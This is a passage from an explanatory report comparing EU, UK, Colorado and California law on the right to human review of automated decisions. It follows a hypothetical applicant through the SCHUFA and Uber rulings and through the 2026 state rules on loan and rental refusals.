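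The agency could report that the automated agent handled 40 percent of calls, but some of those callers may have hung up in frustration or accepted a wrong answer. Someone asking about opening hours probably didn't need a person, while someone whose disability payment had stopped probably did, yet both calls count the same in that percentage. To find out whether the human route works, the agency would have to count how many callers ask for a person, how many reach one that day, and how many call back within a week about the same problem.

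## What has Europe's right to human intervention achieved?

Since May 2018, people in the European Union have had a right to human intervention in some automated decisions by companies and governments. The right has helped some of them find out how software assessed them, and courts have refused to let organisations avoid it through minimal human involvement. There is much less evidence that it has changed many decisions.

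The right is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. It comes from a 1995 directive that required member states to let people refuse significant decisions based solely on automated processing that evaluated them personally.

### What Article 22 restricts

In *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), the Court of Justice of the EU set out three conditions for the article to apply. There must be a decision, it must be "based solely on automated processing", and it must affect someone legally or in a similarly significant way. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example. The software doesn't have to use AI, so the article could cover a system like Michigan's MiDAS, whose fixed rules would have kept it outside both American federal memos.

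An organisation may make such a decision in three situations:

- The decision is necessary for a contract with the person.
- EU or national law authorises it and provides suitable safeguards.
- The person has explicitly consented.

When the organisation relies on a contract or consent, it must at least let the person obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. EU lawmakers did not spell out the safeguards for decisions authorised by law, but the Court of Justice has said that those safeguards must include the same three rights. Tighter limits apply to decisions based on sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

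Suppose Ruth lives in Lyon and applies for a loan online. If the bank relies on her consent to automate the decision, she can withhold that consent, which is close to an opt-out. If it relies on the contract instead, software can refuse her application, and she can ask for a person to intervene only afterwards.

Lawyers disagreed for years about whether Article 22 was a prohibition or only a right that people had to invoke. Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler (2022) reviewed the debate in *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making*. If it were only a right, a bank could automate every refusal until somebody objected. The Court of Justice chose the stricter reading in 2023, calling the article "a prohibition in principle", so a bank needs one of the three exceptions even if no customer complains. In his commentary *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)*, the lawyer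 Thomas Helbing connects the ban with human dignity and the idea that nobody should become the mere object of a machine's decision.

However, all of this applies only to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Under Article 22, the fraud findings that Michigan's computer made alone would plainly have met that condition. Whether the findings it passed to an investigator also met it would have depended on what the investigator actually did. The state later reversed many of those findings too.

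### When a credit score is the decision

The most important ruling on Article 22 concerned SCHUFA, a private German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. A lender refused a loan to a woman, whom the Court of Justice calls OQ, after SCHUFA sent it negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA to give her the data it held about her and to erase some entries that she said were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but refused to disclose which factors it used and how it weighted them, saying this was a trade secret. It added that the lenders made the decisions.

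In October 2018, OQ complained to the data protection authority in the state of Hesse. The authority rejected her complaint in June 2020, and she appealed to a court in Wiesbaden. That court asked the Court of Justice whether producing the score was itself an automated decision.

As Verfassungsblog (2023) explained, the difficult question was whether a score counts as a decision when another company acts on it. Nobody disputed that Article 22 covers refusals of credit or that SCHUFA's scores are automatic. The Court ruled that a score counts as a decision if the other company "draws strongly" on it. It relied on the Wiesbaden court's finding that banks almost always refuse a consumer's loan when the score is low.

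The Court also worried about circumvention. If only the bank's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its scores. The bank might have a duty to explain, but it generally wouldn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, so the customer could be left without a useful answer from either company.

The ruling made scoring of this kind unlawful unless one of the exceptions applies. It didn't give OQ a loan or decide whether SCHUFA had broken the law. According to Michalsons, a law firm, the case went back to Wiesbaden so that the court there could decide whether a German law authorised the scoring. By then more than five years had passed since OQ's complaint, and SCHUFA said it had erased the score she was challenging.

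Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* read the judgment as covering cases where bank employees took part but followed the score. That seems right for scores from an outside agency. But the Court did not say how often a bank must follow a score to count as drawing "strongly" on it. A bank that refuses 98 of every 100 people with low scores clearly draws strongly on them, but a lawyer could argue either side if it refuses 60.

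If the score counts as the decision, the ruling may also mean that Ruth's right to human intervention is against the agency that produced the score. Someone there could correct a false record of an unpaid bill but couldn't approve her loan, so she would still have to persuade the bank to look again.

### Drivers and the "symbolic" human

In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal considered a more familiar arrangement, in which the company using the software said its own employees had checked the results. Uber had deactivated several drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. WageIndicator's case summary, *April 2023*, reports that the drivers received a notice but had no personal contact with the company and no hearing. They could no longer work through the app and lost a significant part of their income.

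Uber argued that Article 22 didn't apply because members of its risk team in Kraków investigated every case by hand after the software signalled possible fraud. The court accepted that a company can avoid the article through human involvement, but only if it is meaningful. It found that Uber had not shown the team's work to be much more than "a purely symbolic act". The court had no examples or figures for cases in which the team spoke to a driver after a temporary block and then decided whether to make it permanent.

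Eurofound, an EU agency that studies working conditions, reports that the court rejected Uber's human-in-the-loop defence, and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment* reports a finding that the decisions were solely automated. (The last lines of WageIndicator's summary state the opposite, which doesn't fit the reasoning set out just above them.)

The court ordered Uber to give the drivers the personal data behind the deactivations so that they could check whether the data were accurate and the decisions lawful. Uber could not refuse the request entirely by citing trade secrets. Six months later, according to Eurofound, a court ruled that Uber had failed to comply.

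On the same day, the appeal court ruled on two related cases. In one, Uber drivers wanted to know how the company matched them with passengers, set prices and calculated ratings. In the other, drivers for Ola, another ride-hailing firm, asked about a "fraud probability score" and an "earning profile". Software that offers a driver worse trips may cut their income, as a suspension would, but there is no single moment when the driver could ask for a person to intervene.

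UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) describes an earlier Amsterdam case. In April 2021 the court ordered Uber to restore, within a week, the accounts of drivers it had dismissed in the United Kingdom. Uber had not defended the case, so the court never tested the company's account of what its staff did. The case is therefore weaker evidence than the appeal rulings of how an employer would fare if it did defend itself.

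The table applies these rulings to Ruth's loan. The answers assume that a refusal affects her significantly.

| How the bank decides | Does Article 22 apply? |
|---|---|
| Software refuses her, and nobody looks at the file | Yes |
| An employee confirms every refusal without checking it | Probably, if other courts follow the Amsterdam one |
| An employee nearly always follows an outside agency's score | Yes, to the agency's score |
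| An employee nearly always follows the bank's own score | Unclear, since the SCHUFA case involved two companies |
| An employee studies the file and is free to overrule the software | No, even if she repeats the software's mistake |

The last row is the most troubling because Ruth loses her right under Article 22 to ask for a better decision if an employee makes a real but poor one. Ruth may also struggle to tell which row applies to her. The GDPR requires organisations to tell people about automated decision-making and the logic behind it, but that duty is tied to Article 22 decisions. A bank that believes its employees are sufficiently involved may therefore say nothing, and Ruth would have to challenge that belief without seeing how they work.

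### How much do people use it?

There is little public record of how the right is used day to day. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* describes SCHUFA as the first case in which the Court of Justice interpreted the article, five and a half years after it took effect and 28 years after the directive. National regulators have sometimes enforced the article. In 2021, Italy's data protection authority fined the food delivery company Foodinho €2.6 million for several violations, including its failure to give riders a proper way to obtain human intervention and contest decisions by its algorithms.

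The record is thin partly because the GDPR doesn't require organisations to publish how many people ask for human intervention, how long they wait or how often a reviewer changes the result. The EU's rules for online platforms do require reports on complaints, so the European Commission can count how many users appeal and how many succeed. A bank, for example, has no similar duty to report whether its customers use Article 22 or what happens when they do.

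Few complaints would not prove that the article has failed. Because it is a prohibition, it may have stopped some organisations from automating decisions, leaving people with no automated system to complain about. It may equally have led companies to add an employee who clicks "confirm" on automated decisions. Both responses would result in few complaints, and only an inspection of a company's procedures could distinguish them.

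So far, courts have mainly helped people understand automated decisions. In a 2025 case about an Austrian woman who could not get a phone contract costing €10 a month, the Court of Justice held that people are entitled to an intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles behind an automated credit assessment, and that a complicated formula is not enough. An explanation helps people contest a decision, but the person reviewing it must still be willing to change it.

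### Britain replaces the article

The United Kingdom kept Article 22 when it left the EU but has since loosened it. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaces the article with Articles 22A to 22D, according to EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making*. For most solely automated decisions, a British company no longer needs one of the three exceptions. It can usually rely on any of the ordinary legal grounds for using personal data, including most of its own legitimate interests. Stricter conditions remain for decisions that use sensitive data.

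The company must still tell people about significant automated decisions, let them respond, provide human intervention on request and allow them to contest the result. Britain has mostly given up the prohibition but kept the right to appeal. The White House made a similar change to American federal policy in 2025, removing the opt-out but keeping human review.

The British text is better than the European one in one respect. It defines a decision as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in it, so people don't have to rely on a court to read that condition into the law. But ministers can make regulations about what counts as meaningful, and a broad definition could reopen the loophole for token human involvement.

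### The proposal to amend Article 22

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed changing Article 22 as part of its Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's technology laws. Rijo (2026), in *Explaining Digital Omnibus*, reports a promised saving of €5 billion by 2029. The Commission's text would have allowed solely automated decisions under listed conditions, instead of giving people a right not to be subject to them.

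EDRi (2026), a network of European digital rights groups, objected that this would turn a prohibition with limited exceptions into "a permission with conditions". The conditions were much the same, so the difference is partly symbolic. But courts usually read exceptions to a prohibition narrowly, and the SCHUFA ruling rested partly on the article's purpose of protecting people.

The Commission has also proposed changing the contract exception. At present, a bank may struggle to show that automating loan decisions is "necessary" for the contract if its employees could easily make them. Under the proposal, automation could be necessary even where a person could make the same decision.

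Governments were divided. An early draft in the Council, where the member states negotiate, dropped the amendment and left Article 22 unchanged, which EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed. A second draft in April restored part of the amendment. The Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), a note to the negotiators, explains that this version kept the prohibition but clarified in the preamble that a company would not have to show that only software could take the decision. The Council's May draft also kept the rights to human intervention, to state one's view and to contest the decision.

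The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October 2026, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026). Rudl (2026) reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* that Germany, Austria and Estonia voted against it, though the objections he describes concerned cookies and the lack of an impact assessment. The European Parliament expects to settle its own position in February 2027, after which the institutions will negotiate. The existing Article 22 remains the law until they agree.

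If the spring compromise survives, it will probably make little difference to people who already ask for a review, because they could still ask. It would matter more to people who never ask, because they would lose part of the argument that a person should have made the decision in the first place.

### What the AI Act adds, and when

The EU AI Act's rules for high-risk AI apply whether or not a decision is "solely" automated. They cover uses such as screening job applicants, assessing credit and deciding who qualifies for public benefits, even when an employee makes the final decision.

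Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. An overseer should be able to understand the system's limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output, and override or stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. These requirements are sensible and address several of the reasons why review fails, but they don't entitle Ruth to have anyone reconsider her case.

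A separate provision gives her a right to an explanation. If a bank refuses her a loan on the basis of a high-risk system's output, and she believes the refusal harms her health, safety or fundamental rights, she can ask the bank to explain the AI's role and the main elements of the decision. This would help her in the case in the table's last row, where Article 22 gives her no rights. She would learn why the bank refused her, but she would need another law to make it reconsider.

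The AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from August 2026, but another part of the Digital Omnibus postponed them. *Daten-Omnibus* (Cornelißen, 2026) notes that the new deadlines have been in force since July. The oversight duties now start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring, credit and benefits, and on 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. The starting date for the right to an explanation is less clear because that right is in a different chapter of the Act. Since it depends on a system being classified as high-risk, it will probably have little practical effect before December 2027.

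### The trouble with "solely"

Because the right covers only fully automated decisions, organisations have a reason to add a person before the decision is final, where people seem to help least. If a bank's software refuses Ruth on its own, the bank owes her an appeal, but if an employee looks at every refusal first, it may owe her nothing under Article 22. The bank can therefore replace an appeal with routine checking, usually the weaker safeguard, and still comply with the law.

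The Amsterdam ruling limits this by making the company prove that its employees did something. But it took a lawsuit to find out whether they had, and most people won't sue over a loan. A company can also produce convincing records of poor review. Suppose one employee handles 160 refusals in an eight-hour day, which is three minutes each. She opens every file, writes a sentence of reasons and overturns two decisions. Her work is more than symbolic, but relying on her to catch the software's mistakes would be a considerable risk.

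Lawmakers could instead base the right on how much the software influenced the result, as the Court of Justice did for credit scores and as American drafters have tried to do with thresholds such as "a principal basis". Software influences almost every office decision, so a rule this broad could be expensive. The expense is a good argument against banning all such decisions, but a weaker one against reviewing them on request, because few people ask. A law could give Ruth a review of any significant refusal that software strongly shaped, even if an employee had already signed it, and require the bank to show that the reviewer had the time and authority to disagree.

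## What will Colorado and California law give someone turned down by an automated system?

From 1 January 2027, a Colorado landlord who turns someone down based on a software score will have to explain the decision within 30 days and, if commercially reasonable, have a person reconsider it. A large California landlord will have to offer either an opt-out beforehand or an appeal to a person afterwards, unless an employee with the right knowledge and authority took part in the decision. Neither state guarantees that an applicant can avoid the software.

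Suppose Ruth applies to rent a flat from a letting company. The company's software reads her application, searches its records and scores her 41 out of 100, mainly because it has confused her with a woman of the same name whom another landlord evicted. A leasing agent sees the score and turns Ruth down. Her options depend on whether the flat is in Colorado or California.

### Colorado's abandoned act

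Colorado passed a broad AI law in 2024, Senate Bill 24-205, but it never took effect. It would have let Ruth appeal against the refusal, with human review "if technically feasible". The company could have withheld the appeal if appealing was against her interests, for example because a delay might endanger her life. Having a person read a rental application is nearly always technically feasible, so the company would have found it hard to deny her a review.

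The Colorado General Assembly's *Concerning consumer protections in interactions with artificial intelligence systems*, a 2025 bill that failed, would have removed the right to appeal "competitive" and "time-limited" decisions. A decision was competitive if a favourable decision about one person necessarily meant an adverse one for another, as when a job has no openings left. It was time-limited if what was on offer had an end date set before the decision process began. Ruth would therefore have lost her right to appeal as soon as the company let the flat to Ben. She might have lost it even sooner, since a one-year lease arguably has an end date set in advance. The bill addressed a real difficulty, because reversing a competitive decision late usually takes something from the winner, but it would have left many people who were refused jobs and homes without an appeal.

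Legislators postponed the 2024 act from 1 February to 30 June 2026, then replaced it a few weeks before the new date. Governor Jared Polis signed the replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189*, on 14 May 2026, so the old act will never take effect (Morrison Foerster, 2026). The law firm Davis Polk notes that the new act omits the old one's risk-management programmes, impact assessments and duty of reasonable care. Its remaining provisions mostly concern telling people what happened and letting them challenge it.

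The new act has no exception for competitive or time-limited decisions. But it requires human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable", so a company can now argue that a review would cost too much.

### The refusal in Denver

The company must tell Ruth before it uses the software in a decision about her. A prominent notice or link near the application form is enough. The act contains no opt-out, so if she objects to the scoring, all she can do is apply elsewhere.

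The company has 30 days after the refusal to send Ruth a plain-language description of the decision and the part the software played in it. It must also explain her rights and tell her how to find out the software's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of data it used. Without this notice, Ruth would have no reason to suspect that a stranger's eviction is on her file. Federal agencies no longer have a general duty to give people a notice like this.

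The attorney general's office has to write the detailed rules. Its first draft, the Colorado Department of Law's *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Conversational Artificial Intelligence Service Rules* (2026), came out in August. Under that draft, the company would have to give the main reasons for the refusal, and citing its "internal standards or policies" would not be enough. It would also have to disclose Ruth's score and name every source of her data, including the original source if the data came from a broker.

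The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objects to the last requirement. In its *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, Crenshaw (2026) argues that a company with many suppliers can't trace every item and should have to name only categories, such as "public records". Tracing may well be difficult, but if the company tells Ruth only that the eviction came from public records, she won't know which court or broker to contact, and the next landlord's software may make the same mistake.

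Ruth can ask the company to correct the eviction record. She can't ask it to correct the 41 points, because the act excludes "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations" from correction. This may not matter much, because the August draft defines reconsideration after a correction as making the decision again with the corrected data. Under the draft, Ruth's word is also enough if the company got the record from somebody else and has no documents to support it.

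She can also ask for "meaningful human review". Under the Colorado General Assembly's definition, the reviewer must be trained, have "authority to approve, modify, or override" the decision, consider "relevant, available primary evidence" and be someone who "does not default to the system output". The reviewer must also have enough information to understand the output's purpose and material limitations, the kinds of data that went into it and the factors that mattered most. These conditions cover much of what helps reviewers catch errors, but they don't include time, so a reviewer who spends four minutes on each file could probably satisfy them on paper.

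The department's August draft went further. Whenever feasible, the reviewer should not be the original decision-maker or that person's subordinate. Senior managers may not steer or retaliate against the reviewer, who must give reasons specific to the evidence. The company must record what the reviewer saw and whether the reviewer changed the result. Under the draft, ADMT also "may not assist" in the review, which seems to rule out an arrangement like Nevada's, where software proposes the ruling on appeal.

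The reviewer's task depends on what seems to have gone wrong. In one of the department's examples, a tenant loses her home because the software counted rental violations that the landlord had already cleared her of. The software never had a record of the clearance, so checking it would be useless, and the reviewer must look at the tenant's own evidence. In another example, the data are correct and the tenant has always paid on time, but the software still predicts that she won't. The reviewer should then check the software and, if nobody can fix it, decide the case afresh.

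In another of the department's examples, a store's software refuses a shopper a credit card. The reviewer confirms only that the software worked and that the shopper's credit score was below the cut-off. This is hard to reconcile with the act, because a reviewer who checks only that the software applied its rule has arguably defaulted to its output. Such a check also would not reveal whether the rule itself is bad.

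### Is a review "commercially reasonable"?

The act doesn't define the phrase. In August the department proposed weighing the harm to the person, whether it is reversible, how useful the evidence would be, the cost of the review, the company's size and the supply of qualified reviewers. The company would have to prove that a review was unreasonable. The department would presume that review is reasonable where the harm is a "severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need", such as the loss of a home.

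Ruth has a fairly good claim to that presumption, although the company could say that she is free to rent somewhere else. The company could also rebut the presumption by showing that a review "could not change" the outcome, and it has an obvious argument for this if Ben has already moved in. In practice, then, at least those landlords who let their flats quickly might still get the exception for competitive decisions that failed in 2025.

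The deadlines make this quite likely. Suppose the company refuses Ruth on 4 January and takes the full 30 days, until 3 February, to tell her why. She asks for a review the same day. The August draft gives the company 10 days to acknowledge the request and 45 to complete the review, so she may not get an answer until 20 March, 75 days after the refusal. The draft would suspend the adverse outcome in the meantime "where possible". That could keep an existing tenant in her home, but to suspend Ruth's refusal the company would have to leave the flat empty, and few landlords will consider this possible.

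If the company ignores her, Ruth can't sue it under this act. Only the attorney general can enforce the act. If the company can still fix the violation, he must usually give it 60 days, though he can skip this step for knowing or repeated violations. The legislature gave his department $46,190 for the first year, assuming the act would require 0.4 of a full-time employee. That is very little for a law covering housing, jobs, credit and education across a whole state, so one refused tenant probably shouldn't expect an investigation. She can still sue under older laws if, for example, the software discriminated against her because of her race.

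### When does software "materially influence" a decision?

Ruth has these rights only if the software's output "materially influenced" the refusal. Under the act, this means the output must be more than a de minimis (negligible) factor and must affect the outcome, for example by scoring, ranking or recommending. Incidental, trivial and clerical uses don't count, and neither do tools that only summarise or organise a file for a person to read.

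Colorado's test is much broader than Europe's "solely automated" test, because it can still apply when a leasing agent signs off on the decision. How much broader depends on the meaning of "de minimis". The Colorado Department of Law's *Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* (2026) requests comments on two definitions. Under the stricter one, only a "trifling, trivial, or incidental" factor would be de minimis. Under the looser one, a factor could be de minimis if independent information "played a significantly larger role". If Ruth's score counted for a fifth of the decision and her references for the rest, the stricter definition would protect her, but the looser one might not.

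The department chose the looser version in a revised draft on 6 October, according to Crenshaw, but kept a presumption in Ruth's favour. If the agent looked at the score and the decision was consistent with it, the department will presume that the score materially influenced the decision. The company can rebut this by showing that the agent independently studied substantial other information that supported the same result, and had the knowledge and authority to decide for herself.

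Crenshaw objects that this confuses correlation with causation, because it also applies to a careful agent who would have refused Ruth anyway. But it is only a presumption, and a careful agent will usually have notes to rebut it. The Kentucky bail decisions also suggest that people can't always tell how much a score has swayed them. The company knows how its agents work and Ruth doesn't, so it seems fair to ask the company for the proof.

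The October draft also lets companies rebut the presumption by pointing to a fixed cut-off that they apply consistently. Crenshaw would go further and exclude all tools that only apply rules written by people, which would leave out systems like Michigan's MiDAS. If a landlord's program rejects anyone with an eviction on file, Ruth needs a review at least as much as she would after a bad score.

### The refusal in Sacramento

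The California Privacy Protection Agency wrote California's rules and narrowed them considerably before they became final. The November 2024 draft covered software that "substantially facilitated" a human decision. It also let people opt out of some kinds of profiling, such as tracking for targeted advertising, and its list of significant decisions included insurance, criminal justice and essential goods. The agency dropped all of these in May 2025, which accounts for most of the fall in its cost estimate. The final list covers financial services, housing, education, work and health care.

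The agency's most important change was to limit ADMT to technology that replaces or "substantially replaces" human decision-making, which means that a company uses the output to decide without human involvement. *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), the privacy association IAPP's comparison of the two states' rules, explains that to count as involved, an employee must understand the output, analyse it along with any other relevant information, and have the authority to make or change the decision. California sets much the same test for people who review appeals.

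If the leasing agent glanced at the 41 points and clicked "refuse", she fails this test, and Ruth has rights. If the agent understood the score, read the whole application and was free to accept Ruth, the software isn't ADMT. The company then owes Ruth no notice, opt-out or appeal under these rules, even if the agent believed the false eviction record. Europe's test has the same weakness, although California at least specifies what the employee must do.

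For California's rules to apply, the state's privacy law must also cover Ruth's landlord. That law covers only businesses that have more than about $28 million in annual revenue, handle the data of at least 100,000 consumers or households, or earn most of their revenue from selling or sharing data. Many landlords are much smaller than that. Colorado's act has no such threshold and applies even to non-profits.

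Another gap could matter especially in housing, because California's privacy law exempts much of the information in reports that the federal Fair Credit Reporting Act regulates. The exemption also covers a landlord's authorised use of those reports. If the letting company bought Ruth's score from a tenant-screening agency instead of producing it itself, she might have to rely on federal law.

Suppose the company is large, it scored Ruth itself, and the agent accepted the score without real scrutiny. California then requires the company to give her a notice before or when it collects the information it will process. According to Zweifel-Keegan, the notice has to explain her right to opt out, what kinds of information affect the output, how the company uses that output, and how it will make the decision if she opts out. This notice is much more useful than Colorado's advance notice because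 Ruth would know what the human alternative involved before she chose.

But the company doesn't have to let her opt out if it lets her appeal to a person who can overturn the decision. The notice then tells her how to appeal, and she could send proof that she isn't the woman with the eviction. California's general deadlines for privacy requests, which appear to cover these appeals, give the company 45 days to respond, or up to 90 if it tells her it needs longer.

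Ruth gets a full explanation only if she requests it. The company must then tell her why it used the software, how the software processed her information, what it produced and how that affected the result. The ADMT rules don't mention correction, but California's privacy law has a general right to correct inaccurate information, which she could use for the eviction record.

The privacy agency and the state's attorney general enforce the rules, with fines of about $2,700 for each violation or $8,000 for an intentional one. As in Colorado, Ruth can't sue the company for breaking them.

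### The exceptions for work and education

If Ruth applied for a job as a cook at a California hotel, she might not get an opt-out or an appeal. In hiring and admissions, a business doesn't have to offer either one if it uses ADMT solely to assess how well someone would perform at work or in a course, and if the software works for that purpose and does not unlawfully discriminate. A similar exception covers software that allocates work or sets pay.

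The agency also weakened the conditions for these exceptions. The 2024 draft would have required a business to evaluate the software and adopt safeguards before relying on an exception. The final text requires only that the software works and doesn't discriminate, and the business makes the first judgement on both. A rejected applicant would struggle to challenge that judgement, since evidence of discrimination usually appears only across many applications. The business still has to give Ruth notice and explain the decision if she asks, but she would have no right under these rules to have anyone look at it again.

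Colorado has no equivalent exception. If software materially influenced the hotel's decision, Ruth could ask for a review, although the hotel could argue that a review wasn't commercially reasonable once somebody else had the job.

### A choice beforehand or a remedy afterwards

| | Ruth in Denver | Ruth in Sacramento |
|---|---|---|
| Which landlords? | Any size | Those above the privacy law's thresholds |
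| What if an employee also decides? | The act applies if the software materially influenced her | The rules don't apply if she was properly involved |
| Before the decision | Notice, with no opt-out | Notice, with either an opt-out or details of an appeal |
| Explanation after a refusal | Within 30 days, without a request | On request |
| Human review | To the extent commercially reasonable | Required if the landlord offers no opt-out |
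| Time allowed for review | 45 days in the August draft | 45 days, or up to 90 |
| Who enforces? | The attorney general | The privacy agency and the attorney general |

When Ruth applied, she didn't know the software would confuse her with someone else, so she had no reason to opt out, and an appeal is more useful to her. Someone who already knows that landlords' software makes this mistake about her would want to opt out, especially in a city where good flats go within days and an appeal comes too late.

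Tenants would therefore benefit from having both an opt-out and an appeal, but California requires only one and lets the landlord choose. Most landlords will probably choose the appeal because it needs fewer staff. The opt-out may therefore be rare, even though it is the closest thing in either state to the human alternative that the White House described in 2022.

California's duty is firmer for the companies it covers, because they can't refuse an appeal because of its cost. Colorado's duty is easier to dispute but applies to many more decisions. A small landlord whose agent relies heavily on a score will have a duty to Ruth in Denver but probably not in Sacramento.

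Both states also give companies a reason to involve people. In California, a landlord can avoid the rules by having a competent employee properly consider every application. That might be good for tenants if the employees really did it, but, as in Europe, Ruth would get a routine check instead of an appeal. In Colorado, the looser meaning of "de minimis" creates a similar incentive, but the landlord has to show that other information played a significantly larger role than the score.

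In Colorado, it isn't yet clear who is responsible when an outside firm runs the software. The act places the duties on the "deployer", and the Colorado Department of Law asked whether its rules should state that a company can deploy software through a vendor. Without such a rule, a landlord might tell Ruth to ask the screening firm, which might tell her to ask the landlord.

Neither state's law would help much with Ruth's unemployment claim. California's rules cover businesses, not state agencies. Colorado's act covers decisions about public benefits, but its duties apply to a "person doing business in Colorado", which may not include the state itself. Even if it does, the act excludes activities relating to fraud prevention, so it probably wouldn't cover a false fraud finding like those in Michigan.

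### Does 1 January 2027 still hold?

California's rules are final, and their start date looks secure. When Zweifel-Keegan compared the two states' laws on 20 November, both were still due to take effect on 1 January.

Colorado's act will also start then unless a court or the legislature intervenes, but the rules that explain it may be late. The act requires the attorney general to adopt rules by 1 January and separately provides that it takes effect that day, for decisions made from then on. Davis Polk describes the start as conditional on the attorney general finishing the rules in time, but the act contains no such condition. If the rules are late, Ruth should still have her right to a review, but nobody will have settled what "commercially reasonable" means.

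The Colorado Attorney General's *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking* page sets out a tight timetable. The department published its first draft on 11 August and took comments until a public hearing on 26 October. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reports that business groups used the hearing to ask for more time to comply. The privacy group EPIC and two consumer organisations pressed for stronger rules. No final version seems to have appeared by early December. Colorado rules normally take effect no sooner than 20 days after publication, so the department would have to publish the final rules by about 12 December for them to bind companies on 1 January.

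Crenshaw wanted at least twelve months between the final rules and the first duties. The department offered only an assurance that the attorney general would concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjusted. Crenshaw is right that the assurance isn't binding. Phil Weiser, the attorney general, also leaves office in January because of term limits, so his successor will decide whether to honor it.

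xAI, which makes the Grok chatbot, sued in April 2026 to challenge the 2024 act, and *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit* (Mills, 2026) reported in October that enforcement was suspended. The article does not make clear how long the suspension lasts or whether it covers the new act. The suspension has made no practical difference so far because neither act's requirements have taken effect. The department's promise to focus on the worst violations suggests that it expects to enforce the new act in January.

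Courts usually dismiss a challenge to a repealed law unless the plaintiff can show that the replacement does the same harm. Colorado has removed the old act's most disputed part, the duty to protect people from algorithmic discrimination. But it still requires companies to make disclosures, and xAI or another company could argue that these violate its freedom of speech. If a court agreed, Ruth could lose her explanation but keep her right to a review, although she would have less idea of what to tell the reviewer.

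The federal government is the larger long-term threat. In December 2025 President Trump signed an executive order against state AI laws. It directed the Justice Department to set up a task force that would challenge them in court and the Commerce Department to identify the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept them. The order criticised Colorado's 2024 act by name for its ban on algorithmic discrimination. But a president can't repeal a state law by executive order. The task force would have to persuade a court that the law conflicts with federal law or the Constitution, and Colorado's new act gives it less to challenge.

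Congress could override, or pre-empt, both states' laws. The House of Representatives voted in May 2025 to stop states enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Its text also covered "automated decision systems", so it would probably have blocked California's ADMT rules as well as Colorado's act. The Senate removed the measure that July by 99 votes to 1, and Congress does not appear to have passed anything similar since. A new bill would threaten Ruth's rights most if it also covered automated decisions made without AI. A narrower bill, aimed at the companies that develop the most advanced models, might not affect a landlord's scoring software.

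## Which other laws require a person to decide, review or answer?

Outside Colorado's and California's general rules, American law mostly guarantees human involvement only for certain kinds of decisions. About a dozen state laws limit how health insurers may use AI to refuse care, typically by requiring a clinician to make the decision. From July 2027, California employers will need a person to back up any dismissal based mainly on software. Many states also let people opt out of some automated profiling, but seldom require a person to take over. People who call a company have no general federal right to reach a human.

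| Law, bill or programme | What a person must do | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Minnesota's privacy law | Nothing explicit, though the business must explain a result and redo it if the data were wrong | In force since July 2025 |
| California's SB 1120 | A clinician decides whether care is medically necessary | In force since January 2025 |
| Medicare's WISeR trial | A clinician finalises any refusal | Began in January 2026; Congress could end it |
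| New York's LOADinG Act | Officials oversee agencies' automated decisions | Signed in 2024, apparently much narrower since 2025 |
| Montana's HB 178 | An official reviews AI decisions that affect people's rights | In force since October 2025 |
| California's SB 7 | A manager reviews automated dismissals | Vetoed in October 2025 |
| California's SB 947 | A manager corroborates automated dismissals | Signed; starts on 1 July 2027 |
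| Keep Call Centers in America Act | An agent takes the call on request | In a Senate committee in June 2026; lapses on 3 January 2027 unless Congress passes it |

### Opting out of profiling

Profiling means using software to evaluate or predict something about a person, such as her income, health or reliability. Twenty states had comprehensive privacy laws by 1 January 2026, according to *A Legal Guide to PRIVACY AND DATA SECURITY 2026* (2026). Most of these laws let people opt out of profiling used in decisions with legal or similarly significant effects.

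WashU Law's *Data Privacy & Consumer Protection* describes the common version of the opt-out, which covers only "solely automated decisions". Its value depends largely on the word "solely". Suppose a large letting company uses software to score Ruth's application for a flat. She can opt out if the software refuses applicants on its own, but if a leasing agent glances at each score and clicks "refuse", the company can argue that the clause doesn't apply. Europe's Article 22 has the same gap.

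Minnesota's clause, as published by the Minnesota Revisor of Statutes, omits "solely" and covers profiling "in furtherance of automated decisions" with significant effects. Perkins Coie's *Privacy Law Recap 2025* reports that Connecticut and Montana have since extended their opt-outs to decisions that are not solely automated. Under Colorado's privacy rules, which are older than its 2026 act, the opt-out depends on how much a person is involved. A business must honour it if nobody takes part in the decision or if someone gives the output only a light review. It may refuse if a person meaningfully considers the data and can change the result. A large Denver landlord might therefore owe Ruth an opt-out under the privacy law, even though the new act doesn't contain one.

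Opting out of profiling still doesn't guarantee a human alternative. The business has to stop profiling Ruth, but the usual clause doesn't require an employee to assess her instead. It also sets no deadline for such an assessment and no rules for what the employee should consider.

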